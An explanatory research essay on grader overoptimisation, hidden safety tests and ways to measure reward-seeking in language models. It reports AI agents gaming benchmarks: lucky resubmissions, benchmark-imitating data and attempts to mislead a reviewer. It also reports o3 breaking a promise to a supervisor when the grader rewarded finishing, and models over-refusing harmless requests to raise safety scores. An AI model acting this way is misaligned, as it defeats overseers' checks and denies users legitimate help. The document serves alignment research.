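Scores from an old grader and a new one aren't directly comparable, but developers can partly solve this by saving old answers and regrading them with the new grader. Suppose model A scored 80 under the old grader and model B scores 76 under the new one. If the new grader gives A's saved answers 70, B leads by 6 points under the same standard. But if the developers built the new grader from exploits found in A's answers, it may catch A's faults better than B's, which would bias the comparison in B's favour.

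The drawback of freezing a grader is that every loophole stays open for as long as the grader is in use. A frozen grader can also stop being informative. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues found that after 600 steps of training, all eight of the fine-tuned policy's answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions. The rubric score could no longer distinguish between those answers, many of which contained self-praise instead of a response to the question.

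Updating can correct such errors, sometimes without outside help. In Zhu and colleagues' ordinary training runs, the changing judge's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, while the frozen judge's stayed at 84.8%. On misleading questions, though, the changing judge's agreement fell to 74.4%. The judge's own verdicts would not necessarily show whether it had improved or worsened, because a judge that has learned the policy's faults will accept them.

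A small number of outside labels can reveal a collapse in the judge's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimated this accuracy repeatedly from samples of only 32 labelled answers. The estimates averaged 90.5% for the healthy run and 73.3% for the damaged one, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. With samples this small, a fall of two or three points would look like chance. With 256 labels, the standard deviations were 1.1 and 1.7 points.

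## Can a fixed set of safety tests withstand sustained optimisation?

Some AI safety researchers think that no repair can make a grader's score safe to maximise. They argue that a strong enough search over possible outputs will find the ones the grader wrongly scores highest, so a safe design should never depend on maximising that score.

The argument assumes that every grader badly overrates some outputs and that the search is powerful enough to find them. Giving the system a simple goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. If an AI system picks whichever plan a grader expects to produce the most diamonds, it will tend to pick plans whose results the grader misjudges, such as a plan to make something the grader mistakes for diamonds. A better grader makes fewer errors, but the search then concentrates on the errors that remain.

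The board game Go provides some evidence that even excellent systems have exploitable weaknesses. The program KataGo plays better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo. A later version won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the about 2,000 it needs for superhuman play.

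The usual reply is that developers can limit how hard they search for high-scoring answers. A person planning a trip to the shops considers a few routes and is unlikely to find one that exploits a flaw in their own judgement. Similarly, if a model writes a disastrously overrated answer only once in a million attempts, best-of-16 sampling will almost never find one. But reinforcement learning can find such answers much faster than random sampling because it builds on partial successes, and competition may push developers to search harder than is safe.

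Another reply is that a grader used in training only has to be accurate about what the policy currently writes, as long as people keep correcting it. This is compatible with a more careful form of the pessimistic argument, in which it is a mistake to build systems that want high grades but not always a mistake to use grades in training. A student who wants high marks has a reason to look for the examiner's weaknesses that a student who wants to learn chemistry lacks, though both may study hard.

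### AI agents that optimise safety tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents optimised a model against a fixed set of tests. The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better.

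An agent proposed a training method, a monitor checked its code, and the model then trained with that method for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising for but never saw the questions. Each search lasted up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

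$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gaps closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%, so it scores lower than a method that closes 30% of each. If the score on any benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

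The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check was fairly weak. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the same researchers' account on Anthropic's alignment blog, explains that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points would usually pass. Instruction-following declined in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a decline in all ten models.

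### Results on tests the agents never optimised

For each failure, the researchers stored one further benchmark where the agents could not read it. In all ten cases, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

Some hidden benchmarks were more independent of the visible tests than others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the hidden test used a new setting in which the model uses tools. For power seeking, it used different games from the same collection as the visible tests. For privacy, it was another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. A grader's errors could carry over more easily to the power-seeking and privacy tests.

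The researchers also ran open-ended audits with a tool called Petri. One language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits, so any blind spot it has could affect the results for all ten failures. But in these main experiments the agents got no feedback from the audits, so they had no direct way to learn to exploit that judge.

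For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, with 100 conversations each.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

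Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Overoptimisation could produce this pattern, but so could a floor effect or noise. The best prompt-injection score is already close to the minimum of 1, and the difference between 5.4 and 5.7 on deception is well within the margin of error. Reliably detecting a real difference of a quarter of a point would take roughly 2,500 conversations per method.

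### What happened with only one benchmark

When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. The agents would normally have optimised all three.

The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own scores, but the average change on three other measures was within 0.03 of zero. One of those measures was the share of harmless requests that the model answered, so a model that refused more of everything could do better on the safety benchmarks and worse on this measure. That cannot fully explain the result, because two of the three measures fell for each team, so at least one safety benchmark must have fallen each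 time.

Refusing more was also an easy way to get a high score. On HarmBench, the methods rejected for excessive refusal closed an average of 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week optimising Petri scores directly for ten kinds of failure at once. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the program rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best accepted attempt scored 21.6 and only just passed the refusal check. With hundreds of attempts and a noisy check, the winner probably passed partly by luck.

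In a similar run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a Petri score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence than the hidden benchmarks because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same Petri audits.

### Luck and attempted cheating

Each winning score in the main experiments was the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated it. The inflation also exaggerates the agents' lead over 28 human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. The hidden benchmarks avoid this particular bias because only the visible scores determined the leader.

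A monitor read the agents' work and reasoning afterwards and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases belong to more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result.

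The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, and the agents ran on the same model, so agent and monitor might judge the same behaviour to be legitimate. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

The experiment is a fairly mild test of the pessimistic argument. A reinforcement-learning run can grade many thousands of answers, whereas these agents received about 150 sets of overall scores per failure and could not see which answers the graders had misjudged. The results count against the claim that optimising fixed tests never brings real improvement, but they do not show how the same tests would hold up under a much stronger search.

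### When a model tries to please its grader

Hidden tests are useful against trial and error because the optimiser gets no feedback from them. They are less useful if the trained model can recognise a test and guess which answers will score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

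Best-of-N sampling doesn't predict what a grader will reward, so it can exploit an error only after it happens to sample an answer that the grader overrates. A reward-seeking model could exploit an unfamiliar grader on its first attempt if it correctly guesses what that grader rewards. It could also behave well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, and its test scores would then look the same as those of a model that values good behaviour for its own sake.

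To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority (users, the developer's leadership or EU law) prefers the opposite style. A second set reverses the preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each authority wants but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model cannot simply imitate the behaviour.
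3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each used the style.

If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ wants the opposite, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The test needs graders and users to have conflicting preferences. If the model learned only that graders like double quotation marks, it might infer that users like them too and adopt them to be helpful. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well either, because models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one case, a model chose the user's preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

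The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

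They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

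Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. For one, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, it was 15, compared with 2. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model.

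The increase over training comes from a single run, and the versions tested had not received the safety training that a released model would get. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. But the results still cast some doubt on hidden tests as a safeguard, because a model that behaves honestly when it expects a grader to reward honesty could pass any number of these tests.

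### An experiment that could separate the views

No experiment can refute the claim that a powerful enough search would defeat a given set of tests unless supporters of this pessimistic argument say how much search they mean. The useful question is then whether developers are likely to use that much.

Researchers could build sets of one, three and ten tests for the same failure, keep them fixed, and optimise against each set with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 scored attempts. At every stage, people would judge the leading model's behaviour on new tasks that had not been used to select it. If true quality peaked early regardless of the number of tests, the pessimists would be right about practical systems as well as ideal ones. If each added test delayed the peak considerably, a large and varied set could be a reasonable safeguard for a limited amount of optimisation.

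The experiment would also need to change the model's beliefs about its grader, because hidden tests alone cannot distinguish a better model from a reward-seeking one.

| Why the optimised score rose | Score on hidden tests | Behaviour when beliefs about the grader change |
|---|---|---|
| The model really improved | Rises | Stays much the same |
| The search exploited errors specific to the visible tests | Hardly changes | Stays much the same |
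| The model learned to do what it thinks graders reward | Rises if it guesses correctly | Changes to match the new beliefs |

If behaviour stayed the same, the documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs. Researchers could check for this by including a model they deliberately trained to please its grader. If the method could not detect reward-seeking in that model, a negative result for the others would be only weak evidence that they do not seek reward.
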